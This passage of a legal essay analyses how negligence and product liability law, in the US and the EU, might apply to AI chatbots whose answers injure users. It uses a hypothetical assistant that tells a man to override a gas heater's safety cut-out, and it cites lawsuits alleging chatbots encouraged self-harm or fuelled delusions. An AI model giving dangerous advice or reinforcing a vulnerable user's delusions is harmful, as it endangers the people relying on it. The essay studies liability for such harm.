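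The best-known evidence for that argument is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimates the share of ChatGPT's users who show certain signs in a given week. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* used that total to convert the shares into numbers of people. The last column below applies the same shares to a billion users.

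| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs. OpenAI also warns that its figures could change materially. It has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the rare conversations it is looking for, and when a condition is this rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. But even if five out of every seven people in the psychosis row were false alarms, 160,000 people would remain each week.

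The estimates show that OpenAI knew, by October 2025 at the latest, that a very large number of seriously unwell people were using ChatGPT. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People with psychosis use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else, and a telephone company would also have many customers with psychosis.

Even before then, a company with hundreds of millions of users could have worked out from public figures that many of them would be at risk of suicide. In federal surveys, about one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in any given year.

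The House of Lords considered a similar question about blind pedestrians in *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964). The board's workmen had dug a trench in a London pavement and propped a long-handled hammer across the way to it, which was enough to warn people who could see. John Haley, who was blind, was walking carefully with a stick, but he missed the hammer, tripped over it and lost his hearing in the fall. Only about one person in 500 was blind, but the Lords held that this was common enough that the board had to take blind people into account. A light fence would have protected him at little cost.

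OpenAI estimates that about one user in 670 shows signs of suicidal planning and about one in 1,400 shows signs of psychosis or mania. Both groups are rarer than blind people were in *Haley*, though not dramatically, and the possible harm includes death. OpenAI could also expect users with these signs every week, whereas a blind person might never have come near the single trench the board dug. Vulnerable users are therefore foreseeable as a group, and a claimant from that group can argue about breach, as Haley did, instead of relying on a rule about the extent of the harm.

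Whether a developer could foresee fragile users is a separate question from what it should have done for them. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. It reports that its automatic graders found 92% of the updated model's answers met the company's standards, compared with 27% for the version released that August. A claimant would say the problem was plainly fixable, since the company made this improvement in under three months. The developer could reply that it chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 27% is a poor guide to everyday use. It could add that the clinicians who reviewed its models' answers agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. If specialists disagree about how to respond to a distressed person, a jury should be slow to call a particular response careless. But few specialists would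 defend encouraging a suicide attempt. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a Californian with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT did this.

OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. A claimant injured by a later model can therefore ask for the test results and, if they were poor, what the company did about them.

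A developer's knowledge of a particular user can raise the standard of care further. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker already blind in one eye lost the other when a chip of metal flew into it. The House of Lords held that his employer, which knew about his bad eye, should have considered giving him goggles even if it didn't need to give them to everyone. This reasoning is a problem for OpenAI in the Raine case, because if Adam told the chatbot about his earlier suicidal thoughts, as the company says in its defence, its own system had received notice of his vulnerability.

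### Taking the prompt as the developer finds it

Judges often put the eggshell rule in the form that a wrongdoer must take his victim as he finds him. It is tempting to say that a developer must likewise take the prompt as it finds it. The argument would run as follows:

1. A wrongdoer pays for the whole of an injury, even if the victim's unusual constitution made it unforeseeable.
2. A user brings his prompt to the conversation much as he brings his body to a road accident. The developer can't choose it or inspect it in advance.
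3. The developer invites prompts from everybody and earns money by answering them.
4. It should therefore pay for whatever follows from an unusual prompt, even if nobody could have foreseen it.

This would decide the heater case against the developer, who would be responsible for the Portuguese, the misspellings and the error log. But the conclusion leaves out the word "wrongdoer". The eggshell rule determines how much someone pays after they have done something wrong, and often nothing would have gone wrong without the odd prompt.

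The man's diseased heart affected only how badly he was injured, whereas the wording of his question was part of the reason he was injured at all. If a healthy man had followed the same advice, his room would still have filled with carbon monoxide, and he would still have a claim, though a smaller one. If the man with the diseased heart had asked his question in plain English, the assistant would have told him to turn off the gas and call an engineer, and nobody would have been hurt.

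The eggshell rule adds nothing to the argument that the developer had already done wrong by releasing a model it had not tested properly, and that the prompt only determined who was harmed. If the claimant can prove that, he should win under *Hughes v Lord Advocate* and § 29 of the Restatement, which don't require the exact way an accident happens to be foreseeable. If he can't, applying the eggshell rule to odd prompts would make the developer liable without any carelessness. That would be stricter than product liability, which requires a defect.

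The analogy does work when the prompt only makes a bad answer worse. Suppose the assistant carelessly told everyone with this heater to override the cut-out for ten minutes, and the man's garbled message also made it omit its usual advice to open a window. Other users got headaches, but he spent three weeks in hospital. The developer wronged all of them, so it should not owe him less because his message was garbled.

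A user's fragility can play the same role as an odd prompt. If a flattering chatbot harms a paranoid user but would not have harmed an ordinary one, his illness determined whether any harm occurred. Courts should therefore ask whether an unusual feature of the user or the message determined if there was an injury at all, or only changed the severity of an injury the developer had wrongly caused.

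The comparison is fairer for people who write oddly because English is their second language, because they are dyslexic or because they have had a stroke. They can't easily change how they write, just as Haley couldn't see the trench, and the company has invited them to use the product. Section 31 mentions "other characteristics" besides illness, but it applies only after a wrong. These users matter earlier, when the jury considers breach. A developer that tests its product only on standard English has overlooked people it should have expected, as the electricity board overlooked blind people.

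### The rule for rare allergies

Product law has a rule that fits odd prompts better. A shampoo that is harmless to nearly everyone can badly injure a person who is allergic to one of its ingredients. FindLaw's *The Eggshell Plaintiff Rule* notes that the eggshell rule covers allergies in theory, but not in every situation. If the shampoo was properly made and labelled, the maker did nothing wrong, so the eggshell rule has no liability to extend.

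Under comment k to § 2 of the American Law Institute's Restatement on products liability, a seller must warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it and consumers don't generally know that it is present or that it is dangerous. According to the comment, "substantial" cannot be defined by an exact figure. The claimant ordinarily has to show that the allergy is not unique to him. The more severe the reaction, the fewer people need to be at risk. A seller need not warn of a reaction that it could not reasonably have foreseen when it sold the product.

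If the rule applied to the heater case, the man would have to show that his message belonged to a class, meaning that other people's messages could trigger the same failure. He would not have to show that anyone else had ever sent his exact message. If mixed-language questions about gas regularly produced dangerous answers, the relevant number would be how many people ask them. If only his forty lines of log had this effect, his message would be like an allergy that nobody else has.

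If a failure of this kind threatens one user in 10,000 and the model has a billion users, it threatens 100,000 people. A federal appeals court considered a smaller version of this problem in *Wright v. Carter Products* (1957). The maker of a deodorant had received 373 complaints of skin irritation after selling about 82 million jars, or roughly one complaint for every 220,000 jars. The court held that the duty to warn did not depend on numbers alone.

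The share of people at risk matters when a warning has to go to everyone. A label about a one-in-10,000 risk is irrelevant to 9,999 of every 10,000 readers, and a label crowded with such warnings hides the important ones. A chatbot, however, can limit a warning to the users who seem to need it. A detector that recognised 80% of the 100,000 people at risk and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of everybody else would warn 80,000 people who needed it and about a million who did not. Around 12 unnecessary warnings for each useful one is a small burden if the danger is poisoning and the warning takes three seconds to read.

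If a developer can direct warnings to the users at risk, 100,000 people at risk of serious injury should count as a substantial number, however small their share of all users, but 100,000 at risk of a mildly confusing answer should not. If the danger affected one user in 100 million, only ten people would be at risk, and the claimant would need to show that the danger was very grave and provide good evidence that the developer could have foreseen it.

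The allergy rule is less useful for vulnerable users than for strangely worded questions. Someone who knows he is allergic to nuts can read a label and put the packet back. A person in a manic episode may not believe he is ill, and may think a warning that the chatbot can reinforce delusions is meant for somebody else. If a warning would not have protected him, his better claim is that the developer should have designed the product differently.

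## When a strange-input failure makes a model a defective product in US law

A claim that the developer should have designed its model differently can rest on negligence or on product liability. To use product liability, the man in the heater case must show that the assistant, or the model inside it, is a product. In theory he then doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but foreseeability still matters in most American tests for a defect. The tests differ on what the developer must have been able to foresee.

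### When a chatbot counts as a product

American courts usually treat a book as a product but not the ideas in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms, ate them, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. The court said aeronautical charts, which other courts had called products, were different because pilots use them as technical tools. It added that software might also be a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed." The heater assistant resembles the encyclopedia because it harmed the man through written advice, but it also resembles the faulty software.

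The fullest ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in April 2023, when he was 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months and grew withdrawn. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously built language models. Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 on the defendants' motions to dismiss, a stage at which she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

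The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway drew on a Florida case in which the plaintiff said Lyft's ride-hailing app had distracted a driver, and the trial court decided that the app was a product. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. Conway treated these as design choices that had made the harmful conversations possible. Her ruling was narrower than Ramakrishnan's description of it as holding that such chatbots are products.

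The man in the heater case should therefore base his claim on the lack of a check on gas advice, rather than on the sentence that told him how to override the cut-out. The developer will answer that this is the same complaint in different words, since a check on advice matters only because of what the advice says. The man can reply that the mannerisms Conway treated as design in *Garcia* included written hesitations such as "Uhm", so a tendency to produce certain words can apparently be a design feature.

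Conway also allowed the negligence claim. She found no authority for Garcia's argument that the company's control over its app created a special duty to prevent suicide. But she applied Florida's "zone of risk" test and held that, by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Garcia had alleged that they knew of the danger, partly because Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. Sayidali points out in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* that on this approach a developer need not foresee the precise sequence of events that leads to a teenager's death.

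The ruling on Google matters most to the heater case, because the developer there also supplied a model for someone else's product. In Florida, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the finished product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm. Conway said that merely publishing similar technology would not make Google a component maker. But the claim could go ahead because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing services that the app needed to run.

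If the heater assistant's developer sold the appliance firm only standard access to its model, the man would have to show that the model itself was defective. If the developer's engineers helped the firm adapt the model for household questions, he could also base his claim on their role in creating the finished assistant.

No jury heard *Garcia*. Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle it and several other suits in January 2026, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The court dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, and it left open whether a chatbot's output is speech that the First Amendment protects.

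Other courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that held in 2025 that Lyft's app is one. In the social media addiction litigation, a federal judge in California allowed product claims about particular features, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. A California jury then found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, although the court had declined to extend product liability to them, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

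Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Claimants' lawyers are preparing for courts to either accept or reject that argument. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence.

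### A safer design for a language model

If the court accepts that the assistant is a product, its design is defective under § 2(b) of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products liability if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the product's "foreseeable risks of harm", and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers call this the risk-utility test because the jury weighs the danger a design change would remove against its cost and the usefulness lost. The test is close to the Hand formula, but the jury judges the product instead of the company's conduct.

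The man does not have to prove that the developer knew of the risk. According to the Restatement's commentary, a seller is responsible for risks that reasonable testing would have revealed, but not for those that were unforeseeable when it sold the product. So the developer will again describe the risk as a strange message, and the man will describe it as dangerous advice about gas.

He could propose several alternative designs:

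- a second model that reads every answer about gas and blocks instructions for defeating a safety device
- more safety training on messages that mix languages or contain error logs
- software that translates and tidies each message before the main model answers it
- a rule that passes questions about safety cut-outs to a human engineer.

The second model is probably his best choice. Because it checks the answer, it could work however strange the question was, and the developer could add it without retraining anything. More safety training might change the model's behaviour elsewhere in ways that take months to discover. Translation could lose an important detail in the log, and human engineers would be expensive for a free app.

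A claimant under § 2(b) does not have to build a prototype, but the man's expert could easily build one. Suppose the expert sends 10,000 mixed-language questions about gas to the original assistant and gets 50 dangerous answers. Adding the second model reduces that to two but wrongly blocks 30 harmless answers. The jury would have better evidence about the alternative than juries get in most machinery cases. The developer could still win if the change created equal or greater dangers, for example by blocking advice to people who smell gas.

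Ramakrishnan objects that asking juries about alternative designs may confuse them if the real complaint is that the developer tested too little and missed a dangerous tendency. An automated search finds a model's parameters during training, so developers do not choose them one by one. The objection is a good one against using § 2(b) for every AI case, but it is weaker here, because someone chose to release the assistant without a check on gas advice.

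### What an ordinary user expects

California lets a claimant prove a design defect in two ways, which its supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when its load of timber began to shift. He jumped off and some of the timber hit him. The trial judge had told the jury to decide whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use. The supreme court ordered a new trial because a maker must also consider unintended uses it could reasonably foresee.

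Under the first *Barker* test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Only the use has to be foreseeable, so the maker may be liable for a danger that nobody in the industry knew about. The test could therefore cover even failures caused by the anomalous tokens of 2022. The Raine family relies on this test against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

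The man can say that people do not expect a household assistant to tell them to disable the device that protects them from poisoning. The developer can reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, but a person may expect an occasional wrong date without expecting such dangerous advice. The developer has a better argument from *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a car's wheel broke loose in a crash and crushed the floor into the driver's feet. California's supreme court limited the consumer test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Drivers know that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but not how its wheels should behave in every collision.

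A jury could decide from everyday experience that gas advice should not involve disabling a safety device. It would have much more trouble judging a subtle error in the assistant's reading of the log. The upstairs neighbour may have no expectations to rely on, because she never used the assistant. Ramakrishnan cites a federal appeals court that rejected bombing victims' claim against a fertiliser maker because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

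### Imputing later knowledge to the developer

Under the second *Barker* test, the claimant must prove that the design caused his injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under § 2(b), by contrast, the claimant must prove the case for an alternative design. The *Barker* court said that the jury could use hindsight to decide whether a design contained "excessive preventable danger".

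Some older decisions went further and assumed that the maker had known of the danger. *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine* (1974) involved something like a strange input. A worker in Oregon was feeding thick sheets of fibreboard into a sanding machine when a thin one got in among them. The machine could not hold the thin sheet and threw it back at him. Oregon's supreme court held that a jury should decide whether a reasonable seller would have sold the machine knowing of that risk, even if this seller had not known of it.

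Under that approach, the court would assume that the developer knew about the fault, so the man would not need to prove that the risk was foreseeable. The court would then ask whether a reasonable company with that knowledge would still have released the assistant.

The result depends on what the court assumes the developer knew. Suppose finding the fault would have cost $3 million, and blocking the man's exact message would have cost $100. If the court assumes the developer knew the message, it counts only the $100, and nearly every harmful answer becomes a defect because one known message is so cheap to block. It would be fairer to assume the developer knew about the class of failure and how common it was. A company that knew its assistant gave dangerous answers to one in 200 mixed-language questions about gas would have added a check.

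Few courts would now hold a seller liable for a danger it could not have discovered. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's supreme court refused to let asbestos companies argue that the danger had been undiscoverable. Two years later, in a case about a drug, the same court limited *Beshada* to its facts. Oregon has since returned to the consumer-expectations test, and § 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability covers only risks that were foreseeable when the seller sold the product.

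### Misuse and missing warnings

A maker must plan for foreseeable misuse, but not for every way a product could hurt somebody. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a student climbs the bars on the back of a wooden chair to reach a bookshelf, and the top bar snaps. The maker is not liable, because it would be unreasonable to require makers to design chairs as ladders. Using a household AI assistant to run a home-made insulin pump is probably the same kind of misuse. Asking the assistant for help in two languages isn't misuse, and neither is following its instructions, which its maker invites people to do.

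A manufacturer may have to warn of a danger even if it could not foresee the exact way an accident would happen. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenage girl in Maryland poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Maryland's highest court upheld the jury's verdict for the friend because the company could foresee that its highly flammable cologne would come near a flame in somebody's home, even though nobody there could have predicted what the girl would do. Similarly, the developer in the heater case could foresee unsafe gas advice without foreseeing what the man would type.

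Under § 2(c) of the Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable warnings or instructions would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting them makes the product not reasonably safe. California applies a similar limit even under strict liability. Since *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), claimants there have had to show that the maker knew of the risk or could have known of it from the best science available. The man would therefore need evidence, such as the 2023 research on languages, that the developer could have discovered the class of failure.

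"AI can make mistakes" is a poor warning about this danger, because it does not tell the reader which answers could kill him. "Do not override a gas safety device on this assistant's advice" is short and would have covered his case, whatever caused the bad answer. It would work best directly beside the answer. A seller should also remove a danger when it reasonably can, so the developer could not use a warning to excuse the lack of a cheap and effective check. (The rule on rare allergies helps to decide how many people must be at risk before a warning is necessary.)

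The man must also show that a warning would have changed what he did. Ramakrishnan notes that many claimants would struggle to prove this, so courts have presumed that people heed adequate warnings. In *Garcia*, Conway did not require the mother to allege a history of heeding warnings, but noted that under Florida law a claimant who did not read a product's warning cannot win by arguing that it was inadequate. A developer could use this rule against someone who ignored a notice beside the chat box. The argument would be less convincing if the only notice was deep in the terms of use.

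### Reports that arrive after release

Suppose the developer released the assistant in January without any reason to suspect the fault. In March three users report that it told them to bypass a heater's cut-out, and the man asks his question in May. Under § 10 of the Restatement, a seller must warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Four conditions have to be met:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
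2. It can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. It can reach them with a warning they can act on.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

These conditions often defeat claims about old machinery, because the maker doesn't know who owns it now. The developer of an online model can show every user a notice within hours. A developer that let people download its model may be unable to reach most of them, but it could still publish a warning and tell the companies it knows are using the model.

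The Restatement says that constantly monitoring products in use would usually be too burdensome, but that a seller with reason to suspect a serious new risk might have to investigate. Three similar reports about gas would give a developer such a reason, and it could check them by sending variations of the users' messages to its own model.

The developer may also have to do more than warn. Under the Restatement, sellers generally have no duty to recall a product unless a government orders it, but in May the developer is still supplying the assistant, much like a drug company that is still selling its drug. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company's duty of care can range from warning about a drug to taking it off the market. On that reasoning, the man could argue that the developer was careless to let the assistant keep answering questions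 about gas in May without a fix, even if it had been careful in January.

### Inferring a defect from the failure itself

Under the malfunction doctrine, in § 3 of the Restatement, a jury can infer a defect even if nobody can find the specific flaw. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and other causes must not be solely responsible. For example, if the driver's seat in a nearly new car collapses at a traffic light, the driver does not have to identify the part that failed. Courts usually apply the doctrine to manufacturing defects, but it can also cover a design that fails to serve the product's obvious purpose.

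The man could say that a household assistant is plainly meant to give safe household advice. He would then have to deal with other explanations, such as a bad instruction from the appliance firm or hidden text in the log. The records of his conversation should settle most of these. The developer would reply that every language model normally gives some wrong answers, so they do not point to a defect.

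Ramakrishnan proposes a similar doctrine for negligence that would apply even if AI models are not products. Once a claimant proved that a model had clearly malfunctioned, the jury could find that the developer had breached its duty, without expert evidence or any other proof of carelessness. The claimant would not have to identify the test the developer should have run or show that anyone could have foreseen the specific failure. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

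He suggests two ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a serious and harmful legal wrong if a person did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. Or it could ask whether the model violated a clear safety expectation held by its user or by other people. The heater assistant fits the second definition well but probably doesn't fit the first, since a person who gave the same advice by mistake would have been careless at worst.

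The doctrine resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") in negligence law. If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury can infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks claimants need similar help against AI developers because the developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Many outside experts used to work for these companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models, so a claimant may struggle to find one who will testify.

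An accident is weak evidence of carelessness unless careless developers cause such accidents much more often than careful ones. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and every developer's model has the same number of conversations. If care makes dangerous gas advice 100 times rarer, about 99% of dangerous answers come from careless developers, and the jury can safely infer carelessness from one. If care only halves the rate, the figure is 67%. If no reasonable test would have found the fault, care makes no difference, so the figure is 50% and a dangerous answer is no evidence of carelessness.

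The inference is therefore weakest for the strangest inputs. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the man's case would still reach a jury, and the developer could show what it had tested. That seems reasonable for an ordinary danger such as gas, because the developer has the records. For a failure like the anomalous tokens before 2023, a jury should put much less weight on the malfunction alone. The man would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused his injury, though Ramakrishnan notes that courts often accept weaker evidence of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

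### Whether negligence is the better rule

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because product liability applies only when someone sells or distributes a product. Suppose a developer used an unreleased model as its own online sales agent, and the agent confirmed a user's delusions about his brother. If the user then attacked his brother, the brother could sue for negligence but not under product liability. The same would be true of people hurt by thieves using a model they had stolen from a developer that guarded it carelessly.

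He also worries that product law would lead a jury to focus on the finished model rather than on how the company tested and monitored it. A claimant can usually add a negligence claim, but courts might not let a jury decide the two claims separately. In a 1998 case about a Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeal court held that General Motors could not have designed the vehicle negligently if its design was not defective. Product law has traditionally focused on consumers, so it could also disadvantage bystanders, as it did in the fertiliser case.

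His last main reason concerns disasters. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. If the developer must pay no matter how careful it was, either catastrophe bankrupts it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save it from liability. This is a good argument about catastrophes, but it has little bearing on heater accidents, which a large developer can afford to pay for.

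Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability because negligence cannot deal with behaviour nobody could have predicted or prevented, since a court has no missing precaution to point to. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He found no case in which a developer had defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. His reply works if the developer had reason to think the remaining risk was large. It does not help someone hurt by a danger that seemed tiny after thorough testing, who would be better off under strict liability.

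Catherine Sharkey, a leading advocate of product liability for AI, has argued that a product claim can already cover a developer's choices about training data and testing. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the product framework can distort how much those choices matter. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue for applying negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the use and the kind of harm, rather than a single rule for all AI. They also think existing law can handle much of the "black box" problem, because a court can judge a company's conduct or a product's design without knowing how the model reached its answer.

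Their approach seems to suit the heater case better than choosing either negligence or product liability for everything. A company distributed the assistant to consumers for a particular purpose, and an expert can test a safer design. The developer's internal sales agent has no consumers, so negligence suits it better. One company could face both rules, just as a carmaker answers for the cars it sells under product liability and for its employees' driving under negligence.

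This approach creates uncertainty because a general-purpose model can move from one use to another within a conversation. A court would have to decide whether a man who asked for a poem and then for help with his heater was using one product or two services.

### What legislators have written about foreseeability

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". But the statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability.

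Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, ending the dispute over whether a chatbot is a service, and let people sue over them in federal court. Its design-defect rule resembles § 2(b) in relying on foreseeable risks and a reasonable alternative design, so it would not make developers liable for every surprising answer. If the bill does not pass before the next Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

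The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, deals with strange outputs most directly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote the bill and published it in July 2026. It has no legal force unless a state enacts it. The bill would treat the most capable general-purpose models as products, and their harmful outputs as part of the product "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen by any person". A developer could not argue in its defense that its model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design".

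Those words would defeat the developer's argument that nobody could have foreseen this exact answer, but they would not make every harmful answer a defect. Courts would still apply their state's existing tests, and the bill adds factors that depend on foreseeability, including whether safeguards were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention" and whether the company tested for the model's "foreseeable uses". For warnings, the standard is what the company "knew or should have known". Under most of these provisions, the man would still have to show that the failure belonged to a foreseeable class.

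The bill would also make it harder for a developer to blame the company that adapted its model. The developer would stop being the manufacturer only if it proved that someone else had changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change proximately caused the harm. Ordinary prompts and routine retraining would not count. If the appliance firm had only told the model to act as a friendly household assistant, the developer would remain the manufacturer. The man could then recover his full damages from the developer if the model was defective and the developer's own conduct was a proximate cause of his injury.

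## Known but undetectable defects in European product liability

In the European Union, the man in the heater case would not have to prove that anyone was careless or, as many American courts require, that a safer design existed. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, including software, regardless of fault. A developer surprised by a failure can raise the development-risk defence, but it must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts in Germany and England have refused this defence to companies that knew of the general danger but had no test that would find the affected item.

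### Which products the directive covers

The new directive applies to products that first reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, and it was never clear whether that directive covered software. A model released in October 2026 could later come under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Where product-safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger.

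Each member state has to pass its own law to implement the directive. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, over three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). If the man lives in Lisbon and Portugal misses the deadline, he can't normally enforce the directive against a private company. Portuguese judges would only have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

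Software counts as a product whether people download it or use it online, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. The appliance firm is also a manufacturer because it built the assistant, which contains the model as a component. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, the man can recover full compensation from either company. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the appliance firm's design or instructions caused the defect. It can't rely on its terms of use, because no contract can limit an injured person's rights under the directive. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

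The developer's best argument against applying the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) at all comes from its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. One recital excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the directive's scope. The EU's Court of Justice had already excluded information in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

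The developer will compare its assistant's answer to the horseradish column, but a person wrote that column and the newspaper only carried it, whereas the assistant's software produced the advice when it ran. According to the same recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". The man therefore has the better argument, though a court could still reject it. The comparison would not help the developer if the assistant had overridden the cut-out itself.

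### The safety people can expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges ask what the public at large can expect, not what this user expected. They consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The last factor helps the man, because the developer could expect people to paste in logs from a heater's app.

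Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by children or by people who aren't concentrating. Warnings don't make a defective product safe, so a developer can't avoid liability by listing everything its model might get wrong. A safer, newer version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. In the relevant recital, the European Parliament and Council wrote that a manufacturer whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This seems to answer the developer's main defence directly for products that learn or acquire new features once they are on the market, but many language models keep the same parameters until the developer replaces them. The developer of such a model could argue that it developed no new behaviour and had the weakness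 all along. That would be an odd defence, because product liability ordinarily covers flaws that existed on the day of release. The recital also rests on a wider expectation that makers will design software to prevent hazardous behaviour.

The EU's AI Act, a separate safety law, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using an AI system in a way that does not fit its intended purpose, but that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The home-made insulin pump would qualify if the developer could expect people to build such pumps, but the man's question was not misuse.

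The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse is slightly wider than the directive's idea of foreseeable use, which a recital limits to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", so it could include even a predictable crime. The difference matters less than it seems because, under the directive, a third party's act, even a crime, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if the product is defective, for instance because it is easy to hack. The injured person's own fault can reduce that liability.

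The Act's definition matters most for high-risk systems, whose providers must assess the dangers of foreseeable misuse. If a provider breaks such a mandatory rule and someone is injured by the danger it was meant to prevent, the court must presume that the product was defective. A chat assistant that only answers household questions is probably not high-risk, but an AI system that controlled the heater's safety cut-out probably would be. This link between the Act and product liability may have little effect for some time. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed a core part of the Act.

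### Help with proof

The man still has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to create a new document, for example by compiling scattered test results into one table.

Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect if:

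- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

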